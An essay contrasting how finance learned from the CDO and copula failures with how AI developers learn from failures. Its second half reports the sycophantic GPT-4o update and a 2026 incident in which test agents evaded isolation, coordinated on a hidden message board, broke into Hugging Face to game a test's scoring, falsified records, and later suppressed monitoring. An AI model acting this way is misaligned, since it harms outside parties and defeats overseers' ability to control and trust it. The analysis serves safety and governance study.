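To create a *mortgage-backed security*, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells claims on the repayments. It divides the claims into *tranches*, which take losses in a fixed order. The junior tranche loses money first, and the senior tranche loses money only after the others are worth nothing. A *collateralised debt obligation* (CDO) is built the same way from bonds or other debts, which can include tranches of mortgage-backed securities.

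Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the method with two bonds, each of which has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The junior tranche fails if either bond defaults, and the senior tranche fails only if both do. If each bond defaults with probability *p* and the correlation between defaults is *ρ*, the chance that both default is

*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

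If the two bonds' defaults are uncorrelated, the senior tranche has a 1% chance of failing. A correlation of 0.1 raises that to 1.9%, and a correlation of 1 raises it to 10%, although neither bond has become riskier.

Repackaging the junior tranches makes such errors worse. If the bonds are uncorrelated, each junior tranche has a 19% chance of failing, and a bank can pool two of them from separate deals to create a new senior tranche with only a 3.6% chance of failing. But if the two deals always fail together, the new senior tranche is no safer than the junior ones.

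Coval and colleagues then simulated 40 CDOs, each containing 100 bonds with a 5% chance of default over five years. They pooled the middle tranches of all 40 into a second-round CDO, which bankers call a CDO-squared. The table shows what happens to two AAA tranches when the original assumptions are wrong.

| Assumption | Senior tranche of an ordinary CDO | Middle tranche of the second-round CDO |
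|---|---|---|
| **Original: 5% default, correlation 0.2** | AAA | AAA |
| **Correlation 0.4** | A range | B range |
| **Correlation 0.6** | BBB range | C, with a quarter of its expected value gone |
| **7.5% default** | AAA | BBB range |
| **10% default** | A range | Below the rating scale, with half of its expected value gone |

Doubling the correlation lowers the second-round tranche from AAA to the B range, where bonds have historically defaulted more than 100 times as often. By contrast, the ordinary senior tranche loses only about 0.01% of its expected value even when the chance of default doubles.

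Many CDOs sold before 2008 resembled the second-round kind, because bankers built them from tranches of *subprime* mortgage securities, which contained loans to people with poor credit. Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012), in *Collateral Damage*, calculated that losses of 8% on the mortgages would typically wipe out the BBB tranches. A CDO built from those tranches would then be worthless, including the part rated AAA. In early 2007, forecasters expected losses of 3 to 5%, about half that level.

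The mortgage pools were also more alike than they seemed. Rating agencies, which grade how likely bonds are to default, gave better grades to pools that mixed loans from different regions. This made each pool more varied, but the pools all came to hold similar mixtures of loans from the same few years, so they were likely to fail together.

### What users of the Gaussian copula knew

To rate or price a CDO, people needed to estimate how many debts might default together. Most used versions of a model called the *Gaussian copula*. *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) traces it to the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek, who developed an early form between 1987 and 1991. He had almost no direct data on how companies' fortunes moved together, so he assumed the most familiar pattern, the bell curve extended to many variables.

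For a very large pool of equal loans, the chance that more than a share *x* of them default is

1 − Φ((√(1 − *ρ*) × Φ⁻¹(*x*) − Φ⁻¹(*p*)) / √*ρ*)

Here Φ is the cumulative bell curve, *p* is each loan's chance of default and *ρ* is the correlation between the values of the borrowers' assets. If *p* is 2%, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation | Chance that over 10% default | Chance that over 20% default |
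|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 0.004% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.6 | 5.4% | 2.5% |

On average, 2% of the loans default in every row, so a record of average losses is little help in estimating the chance of a disaster.

Around 2000, David Li, who had trained as an actuary, extended the method to model when each company would default. He borrowed the mathematics from research on "broken heart" syndrome, in which people become more likely to die after losing a husband or wife. A magazine later blamed his formula for the financial crisis.

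But many of the people who used the model distrusted it. *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* (2014), a companion article by MacKenzie and Spears, describes interviews with mathematical modellers at banks and hedge funds. Of the five who gave their opinion of the model before the crisis, four were critical. The model treated correlation as a property of the whole pool, but to match market prices, modellers had to enter a higher correlation for the safest tranche than for the middle ones.

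They kept using the model mainly because everyone else did. Traders could use it to quote prices in terms of correlation, and accountants trusted a standard model. It also let a bank record the expected profit from a five-to-ten-year deal on the first day, so traders received bonuses long before anyone knew whether the deal had worked. A trader with a better model might have lost money for years while the market kept using the old one.

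The critics mostly worked on CDOs made from companies' debts. MacKenzie and Spears report that the desks handling these CDOs lost heavily, but not enough to destroy a big bank. The ruinous losses came from mortgage CDOs, which cost Citigroup, Merrill Lynch, UBS and the insurer AIG a combined $115 billion. Few banks had modelled the mortgage CDOs closely, and most relied on their credit ratings.

MacKenzie (2011) explains in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* that rating agencies assessed mortgage CDOs in two steps. One group rated the mortgage securities, and another took those ratings as given and analysed the CDO much as if it contained company debts. In 2001 Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between securities backed by subprime mortgages, the same as between companies in one industry. Bankers then used software to find the highest-paying, and probably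 riskiest, securities that would still earn an AAA rating.

The model was flawed, and human judgement made the ratings worse. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, a study of 916 CDOs, found that the unadjusted results of one agency's model were more accurate than the ratings the CDOs actually received.

### Growth ahead of the data

American sales of structured products, the family of securities that includes CDOs, were between $25 billion and $40 billion a quarter for most of 2005. By late 2006 they had reached about $100 billion a quarter. New subprime lending grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006.

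The data used to rate subprime securities began in the 1990s and covered one mild recession and almost continuously rising house prices. Ten years of data contain only two separate five-year periods, so they provide very little evidence about the chance of default over five years, however many loans they include.

Some people did ask what would happen if the housing market weakened. In 2005 the bank Lehman Brothers warned that new BBB subprime securities could lose their rating if growth in house prices slowed to 5%. In March 2007 an investment firm questioned the rating agency Fitch, whose model assumed that house prices would keep rising by a few per cent a year, as they had for 50 years. Fitch replied that the model would break down completely if prices fell by 1 or 2% a year for a long period.

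Mortgage CDOs were also changing by then. They had at first contained a wide mix of assets, but after 2002 subprime securities increasingly dominated them. In July 2005 the industry agreed a standard contract for insuring mortgage securities against default. A CDO could then take on the risk of a security without owning it, and several CDOs could take on the risk of the same security. Cordell and colleagues found that $64 billion of BBB subprime securities ended up backing $140 billion of CDO assets.

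Banks issued 727 mortgage CDOs worth $641 billion between 1999 and 2007, almost two-thirds of that in the final two years. Cordell and colleagues estimate that $420 billion of it was eventually lost. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, count more than 2,000 downgrades of structured products in November 2007 alone.

### Why earlier crises did not prevent this one

Investors had already had several chances to learn. In the 1980s some began using *portfolio insurance*, which means selling more and more shares, or contracts tied to them, as the market falls. This can protect one investor as long as others are willing to buy. By October 1987 investors were using it to protect at least $60 billion of shares. On 19 October American share prices fell by more than 20%. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall portfolio insurance caused, but selling by its users helped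 to disrupt the market they were relying on.

A year later, exchanges introduced automatic trading halts. These could not protect buyers of CDOs, because dealers sold CDOs directly to investors, who often kept them. The broader lesson, that a strategy can stop working when too many people use it, also applied to CDOs, but no rule required anyone to act on it.

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management began trading in 1994 and, by borrowing heavily, earned over 40% in both 1995 and 1996. After Russia defaulted in August 1998, investments that had seemed unrelated lost value together. The fund lost more than $4 billion within months, and 14 banks and brokers took it over for $3.6 billion to prevent a wider panic.

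Buyers of CDOs badly needed to know that correlations can jump in a crisis, but officials mostly treated the episode as a warning about hedge funds that borrow too much. The rescue kept the damage small, so the failure was a near miss for the wider economy, and people often learn little from near misses.

Investors sometimes learned the wrong lesson from past losses. When interest rates fell in the early 1990s, American homeowners repaid their mortgages unusually early, which caused heavy losses on mortgage securities designed to withstand early repayment. According to MacKenzie, people who assessed mortgage securities still focused on that risk in the 2000s. Subprime loans looked better than ordinary ones by that measure, although they were more likely to default.

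The most direct warning came in May 2005, when Standard & Poor's downgraded General Motors and Ford. Some hedge funds had insured the riskiest tranches of corporate CDOs and bought protection on the middle ones. The downgrades raised fears about individual companies more than about the whole economy, so the cost of insuring the riskiest tranches rose while the cost for the middle ones fell. The funds lost money on both changes. On some days the standard copula model could not match market prices at all, but users went back to it once the market calmed. Studying this episode closely might not have helped much, because the people who lost money had relied on correlation staying high, whereas the danger in 2007 was that many mortgages would default together.

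### From the crisis to Basel III

The market reacted much faster than regulators. Sales of structured products fell below $5 billion a quarter in the first half of 2008. This limited new risk but did not protect those who already owned the bonds.

Banking rules were partly to blame. Banks must fund part of their assets with shareholders' money, called *capital*, which absorbs losses. Coval and colleagues explain that the Basel rules, which are international standards for banks, required only half as much capital for AAA securities as for other investment-grade ones. This made sense when AAA meant a very safe company or government, but regulators applied it to structured products without checking that the rating still meant the same thing. About 60% of structured products were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds. Structured products were also more likely to fail in a recession,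 when banks were least able to absorb losses.

In July 2009 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international banking standards, agreed that banks must hold more capital against repackaged securities by the end of 2011. Basel III, published in December 2010, required banks to hold much more of the highest-quality capital, and enough cash or easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The first rules were due in January 2013, more than five years after the crisis began, but the United States and the European Union started a year late. Banks had until 2019 to meet the full capital requirements.

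The committee agreed a final set of changes in 2017. The European Union began applying most of them in January 2025, Britain chose to start in January 2027, and the United States had not adopted them by the end of 2025. But the delay matters less for capital rules than it would for rules about a particular product, because a bank with more capital can absorb losses even from new kinds of securities.

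### Was innovation to blame?

One reply is that financial innovation does more good than harm. Lerner and Tufano (2012), in *The Consequences of Financial Innovation*, point out that scholars have long stressed its importance. Their examples from the 1950s include charge cards and machine-readable cheques, which few people would want to give up. They propose judging each innovation against what would have happened if nobody had invented or adopted it.

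There might still have been a crisis without mortgage CDOs. Ireland had a disastrous property boom that was driven much more by ordinary bank lending than by CDOs. In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund estimated losses from the crisis at $1.4 trillion, of which mortgage CDOs and similar products accounted for $290 billion. Almost half of the total did not involve repackaged debt of any kind.

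These figures probably understate the role of CDOs. MacKenzie argues that CDOs weakened lending standards by replacing the cautious investors who used to buy the riskier mortgage tranches and check the loans behind them. CDOs also concentrated losses in the largest banks, whose troubles spread to everyone else.

Another explanation is that bankers understood the danger but expected governments to rescue them. Gennaioli and colleagues reply that, before the summer of 2007, the price of insuring banks' debts implied that investors thought those debts almost perfectly safe. But the price is better evidence of what investors believed than of what bankers knew, and investors who expected a rescue would also have thought the debts safe. Some insiders clearly had doubts. An analyst at a rating agency wrote in April 2007 that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

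A 2016 study by Thorsten Beck and three co-authors compared 32 mostly rich countries between 1996 and 2010. Countries whose banks innovated more made better use of good opportunities for growth, but their banks were also more fragile and lost more in the crisis. Such comparisons cannot prove that innovation caused either result. If it did, the sensible response is to limit how much people can lose on a new product until it has been through a bad year, rather than ban it.

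### Stablecoins

*Stablecoins* are digital tokens that issuers promise to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. Issuers back most of them with bank deposits, short-term government debt and similar assets. In November 2025 the European Central Bank reported that their total value had passed $280 billion. It warned that a run could force issuers to sell these assets quickly, which could disturb the market for US government debt.

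Money market funds similarly promised investors a substitute for bank deposits at a steady $1 a share, and for decades they nearly always kept that promise. Then the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and one large fund that had lent to it fell below $1 a share. Investors withdrew hundreds of billions of dollars from similar funds until the government guaranteed them.

Stablecoins had a comparable scare in March 2023, when the issuer of USD Coin revealed that about 8% of its reserves were in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. Even if the issuer had lost all of that money, each coin would have had about 92 cents behind it, but the price briefly fell below 90 cents. It recovered after the US government protected the bank's depositors. The rescue prevented losses, but it also means nobody knows how a large run would end.

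Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, estimated in 2025 that money leaving stablecoins raises yields on short-term US government debt two to three times as much as money coming in lowers them. Calm years of growth may therefore lead people to underestimate the effects of a run.

Legislators have acted earlier this time. In July 2025 the United States passed a law requiring stablecoin issuers to back every dollar of their coins with cash, bank deposits, short-term government debt or similar assets. The law takes effect by January 2027. It should rule out the riskiest reserves but still permits deposits in banks that could fail.

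### Finance in four figures

| Measure | Finance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Generation interval** | About 3 years | Mortgage CDOs: mixed assets from 1999, mostly subprime after 2002, standard insurance contracts from 2005 |
| **First use to first clear warning** | 2 to 8 years | CDOs using the 2005 contracts: 2 years; Long-Term Capital Management: 4; mortgage CDOs as a whole: 8 |
| **Warning to fix in general use** | About 1 to 11 years | Trading halts after 1987: 1 year; Basel III: over 5 years until the first rules, over 11 until the full capital requirements |
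| **Worst single failure** | About $1.4 trillion in losses | International Monetary Fund estimate for the 2007–08 crisis, made in October 2008 |

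## How fast AI changes, and how fast its failures are understood

AI companies replace their models far more often than manufacturers replace aircraft or reactors, but how fast the technology changes depends on what counts as a new generation. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.6 in July 2026, with five versions in between, which averages one release every eight weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, also with five versions in between, an average of one every ten weeks.

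These dates come from Epoch AI, a research group that also combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 models set a new record on this index, one every 53 days on average. Some gains were tiny. For example, GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, although its score is uncertain by about two points either way.

The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was much larger, at 24 points, and took 29 months. Progress sped up in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the record rose by 6 points a year before then and by 14 a year afterward. At the faster rate, another 24 points would take about 20 months. The index measures what models can do, not how they fail, so it can't show how much of what people learn about one version applies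 to the next.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing users. It flattered them, but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update reached all users on 25 April. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Users had a fix five days after the update first appeared, far sooner than in any of the cases from aviation, nuclear power or medicine.

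OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked good alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and did not measure how much each change contributed.

OpenAI had also tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. A larger trial would probably not have helped, because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers, and a flattering model does well on that measure.

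### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models worked as *agents*, which use software tools and take many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but they got round its controls and exchanged messages. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into some of OpenAI's own research systems.

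The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **12 May** | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents |
| **Late May** | An OpenAI team notices such messages and forbidden internet access |
| **27 June** | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but they advise that the test need not stop |
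| **5–7 July** | After an outage, OpenAI blocks the known routes and resumes testing |
| **8 July** | Agents find new ways to communicate and reach the internet |
| **11–13 July** | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| **19–20 July** | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were involved |
| **21 July** | OpenAI tells the public |
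| **26 August** | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

OpenAI staff first saw agents using a message board in May, about eight weeks before the company discovered that its agents had attacked another company. Part of the delay came from poor communication within OpenAI. The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance. Once OpenAI made the connection, it stopped the tests almost immediately, and by 29 July it had shut down the family of models mainly responsible.

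Finding out why the agents had done it took longer. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had got them.

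The two explanations point to different remedies. Hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that already have them. Giving agents an acceptable way to give up may help more. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now rewards models in training for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

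OpenAI also had automatic monitors that read agents' written reasoning, which it was already using in much of its other work but had not switched on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Similarly, Boeing had fitted a safer version of MCAS to its military tanker but not to the 737 MAX.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the main version of GPT-5.6. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also isolated its research systems more strictly and put its largest planned training run on hold. As of 26 August, some of its research was still waiting for security upgrades, so the fix was not yet in general use even within OpenAI.

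### Who investigates

Public databases of AI incidents mostly collect news reports. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that these databases omit some of the most useful evidence, such as an agent's reasoning and browsing history, which can be sensitive. Developers hold most of that evidence.

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share some of it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) sorts incidents by how far the agent overstepped its limits and how much it tried to hide. These cases show what can go wrong, but nobody can calculate an accident rate from them without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out.

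Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They investigated the break-in because OpenAI invited them to, and their position was much weaker than the NTSB's after an American air accident.

| | NTSB | Outside investigators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision to investigate** | The law requires it | OpenAI invited them |
| **Scope** | The NTSB decides | OpenAI set the dates; its own response and planned remedies were out of scope |
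| **Evidence** | The NTSB can demand records and testimony | Investigators could ask, and OpenAI chose what to share |
| **Publication** | The NTSB publishes its own findings | Investigators wrote the report, and OpenAI could remove non-public information |

OpenAI was fairly open in practice. It first planned for the investigators to spend two days on site, but invited them back twice, for six days in all. It also gave them more records after they pointed out gaps. The investigators reported that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

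But Wijk and colleagues admitted that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions. An NTSB investigator has less reason to worry, because an airline cannot refuse the next investigation.

The amount of evidence also made the investigation difficult. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it all, although about 5% of the agents in the incident had been running on the same model. They caught several errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. People could not have read everything in the time available, so a more independent investigation would also need more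 time or a more trustworthy tool.

California's attorney general has stronger legal powers but a different purpose. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the attorney general began investigating OpenAI after the break-in and called the incident "entirely foreseeable". The warnings in May and June partly support this, though they are easier to recognise in hindsight.

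The Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from those alleged to be risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified. If the state wins, the order will bind only OpenAI, whereas an airworthiness directive applies to everyone who flies that type of aircraft. Unlike an aviation investigation, a lawsuit also assigns blame, which gives people good reason to say less about their mistakes.

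### What companies must report

California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains that developers must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each violation can cost a company up to $1 million, according to CalMatters (2025).

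The law firm O’Melveny lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring.

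Nobody reported any injuries from the Hugging Face break-in, so the law would most likely cover it only if it qualified as deception. The investigators estimated that agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the cases they examined, which is some evidence of deception. But the law covers deception only if it materially increases catastrophic risk, and it excludes tests designed to provoke deception. The law therefore doesn't cover many near misses that aviation would record.

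Even when an incident qualifies for reporting, the state may learn little about its cause. According to Inside Global Tech's *California governor signs landmark AI safety legislation* (2025), a report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. Companies and members of the public submit reports confidentially through a portal run by Cal OES, the state's emergency office, which will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027.

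The European Union's AI Act requires more. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A voluntary code, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among others, sets deadlines for the first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The code also calls for companies to analyse the cause. These duties apply to models that companies put on the market, so it is less clear whether they cover an internal research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

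Neither law helps much if the company has not noticed the failure. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, but OpenAI did not connect the agents with the break-in until 20 July. Under a 15-day deadline starting that day, its report would have been due on 4 August, three weeks before it published a full explanation.

### What staged release can catch

A popular chatbot accumulates use very quickly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in spring 2025. If each had only one conversation a week, a fault that appeared in one conversation per million would show up about 70 times a day. A trial of 10,000 conversations would have only a 1% chance of revealing it.

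Lack of use therefore rarely delays learning about a popular model. Noticing the harm is harder, because conversations are private and a dangerous answer may seem helpful to the person who receives it. The Associated Press reports that at least eight American states have sued OpenAI over other harms, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children. If the states are right, some of this harm may have developed over many conversations, and a company that watches users' ratings for a few days could easily miss it.

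Releasing a model in stages also does not prevent harm that happens before release. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Testing can be the most dangerous period, because developers switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack the systems around them fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

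If a fault reaches the public, a company can restore the previous version only if it controls every copy, as was the case with ChatGPT. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

### Do fixes carry over to the next model?

Fixes for a particular weakness may not last long. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July after blocking the routes that agents had used, and agents found new routes the next day. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained access to OpenAI's systems by using material that earlier agents had left behind. A problem can therefore pass from one model to another even if the second model did not learn the behaviour in training.

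The underlying tendency, *reward hacking*, is much older. It means getting a good score in a way the designers did not intend. About a decade ago, OpenAI described a program that was supposed to win a boat race but circled to collect the same targets instead of finishing. OpenAI says it has since fixed the vast majority of the tricks it has found, but that all leading language models still reward hack and that the tricks have become more complex.

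Better training might reduce it. OpenAI says it has already used some of the lessons from July in its next models, but the August post gives no figures comparing them with the older ones. OpenAI also promised to test future ChatGPT updates for sycophancy. It can repeat such a test on every new model, so this lesson should carry over better than a correction to GPT-4o alone. Testing can't guarantee, though, that sycophancy won't return in another form.

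Monitoring and isolation also apply to more than one model, but they may work less well as models improve. According to California's complaint, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents used within the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later OpenAI published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. As the Associated Press describes it, the complaint doesn't make clear when the agents interfered with monitoring, so the interference doesn't show that the summer's remedies failed. Still, a monitor that catches misbehavior in one model may miss it in a more capable one, unlike a pressure test, which works much the same way on every boiler.

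In the simple model used earlier, if a new version arrives every eight weeks and a fix takes two days, learning could prevent up to 96% of the accidents a fault would cause. If the fix takes three months and no lessons carry over to later versions, learning prevents none of them. The ChatGPT update resembles the first case. The failures of OpenAI's agents are closer to the second, unless the company's new safeguards keep working on later models.

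Two well-documented failures are too few to show how long learning from a failure usually takes. People noticed both, and a company chose to explain them, so the sample leaves out slower or better-hidden failures. ChatGPT has been public for only about four years, so any harm that takes ten years to appear would not have appeared yet.

### AI in four figures

| Measure | AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
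| **Generation interval** | About 2 months between versions; about 20 months for a larger step | OpenAI and Anthropic releases in 2025–26; the larger step is the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at the recent rate of progress |
| **First use to first clear warning** | 3 days to about 2 weeks | ChatGPT update: 3 days; OpenAI's agents: about 2 weeks from their first message until staff noticed such activity |
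| **Warning to fix in general use** | 2 days to at least 3 months | ChatGPT update: 2 days; OpenAI's agents: unfinished after 3 months |
| **Worst single failure** | Too little data for a figure | About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but there is no reliable estimate of the cost; courts have yet to decide the states' claims about harm to ChatGPT users |

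## What each view recommends for AI

OpenAI quickly corrected the flattering ChatGPT update but was slow to correct its agents' failures. Supporters of trial and error want more quick corrections. Their critics doubt that slow corrections will come in time, so they want to prevent the worst failures or slow the technology down.

### Releasing models and learning from them

OpenAI calls its approach *iterative deployment*, which means releasing models step by step and using each to learn how to make the next one safe. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected AI to go suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world, so it treated early models with great caution and at first withheld its language model GPT-2. The company now expects gradual progress, which would let people practise on models only a little weaker than the next ones.

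Early experience supported this approach. After two years of giving outside developers access to GPT-3 and other models, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. Wildavsky would have expected this, since he doubted that people could foresee a technology's dangers without using it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a stronger example. The company let some staff use a model that could work alone for long periods. The model got around restrictions that had stopped earlier models, a problem OpenAI's tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions and can interrupt it. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and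 OpenAI judged the misbehaviour they missed to be minor.

OpenAI had learned a useful lesson but had not applied it to all of its own research. It published this account on 20 July 2026. The next day, it announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during tests without such monitors.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligent AI could make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In slides for a talk of the same name, Narayanan predicts that AI will transform society over decades. If he is right, the two months between versions matter less than the years that hospitals, banks and factories need to change how they work, and people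 will have time to correct many mistakes.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes both that AI spreads slowly and that strict limits hold back its progress. The Hugging Face break-in also shows that slow adoption does not always protect people. OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not have helped.

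Some writers apply Wildavsky directly to AI law. *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, criticises SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The paper argues that a government committee cannot choose the right safety measures in advance, because people discover them only as AI progresses. It also recommends open-source AI, which lets many people take risks and learn separately.

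Openness gives more people a chance to find faults. But Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice works only if the whole survives when parts fail, and a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. If thousands of products rely on the same downloaded model, they may also all fail at once.

### When there may be no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue for prevention in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide AI development into the time before a system could kill everyone and the time after. Engineers can correct mistakes only in the first period, but their methods have to work in the second. The problem is somewhat like launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repair.

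Yudkowsky and Soares expect the methods to fail because developers train an AI model by rewarding good results, rather than writing goals into it, and the model can produce those results for reasons its developers neither intended nor understand. A weak model with the wrong goals does limited damage, but a much more capable one might behave well until nobody could stop it. They therefore want an international ban on building more capable systems, which governments would enforce by monitoring large collections of AI chips.

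One reply is that smaller failures will come first and developers can learn from them. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, did little lasting damage and led several companies to change their plans. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a remedy for a weak system may not work for a strong one. OpenAI partly agrees, since it calls lessons from earlier models useful but "not definitive" for later ones. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how well lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones, which nobody can measure for a system that does not exist yet.

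A ban would also delay any cures that AI could help find. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the next generation of AI contains a fault that would kill all eight billion people, and that a year's delay has a 10% chance of revealing it. On average, the delay would save eight million lives. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent more than about an eighth of those deaths, the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented. If the chance of the fault were 10%, the delay would save 80 million lives on average, more than AI could save by preventing every death that year. Counting people who would have been born later strengthens the case for waiting, but the result still depends on probabilities that people can only guess.

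Some supporters of prevention want a pause instead of a permanent ban. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Eli Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to agree on an international slowdown with China. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Lifland expects it would take many years to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead over China.

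### Slowing the pace

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They were not asking anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that they wanted a common system because a company that slows down alone falls behind.

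Amodei called for an actual slowdown that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not seriously deceive people or attack computer systems, and studying them would have taught researchers little about models that could. By 2026, models could do both, and he thought that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

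His second essay, published on 30 November, proposes a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let independent evaluators work inside the company. The government could block dangerous training or releases. Companies would also have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and a regulator could lengthen the wait.

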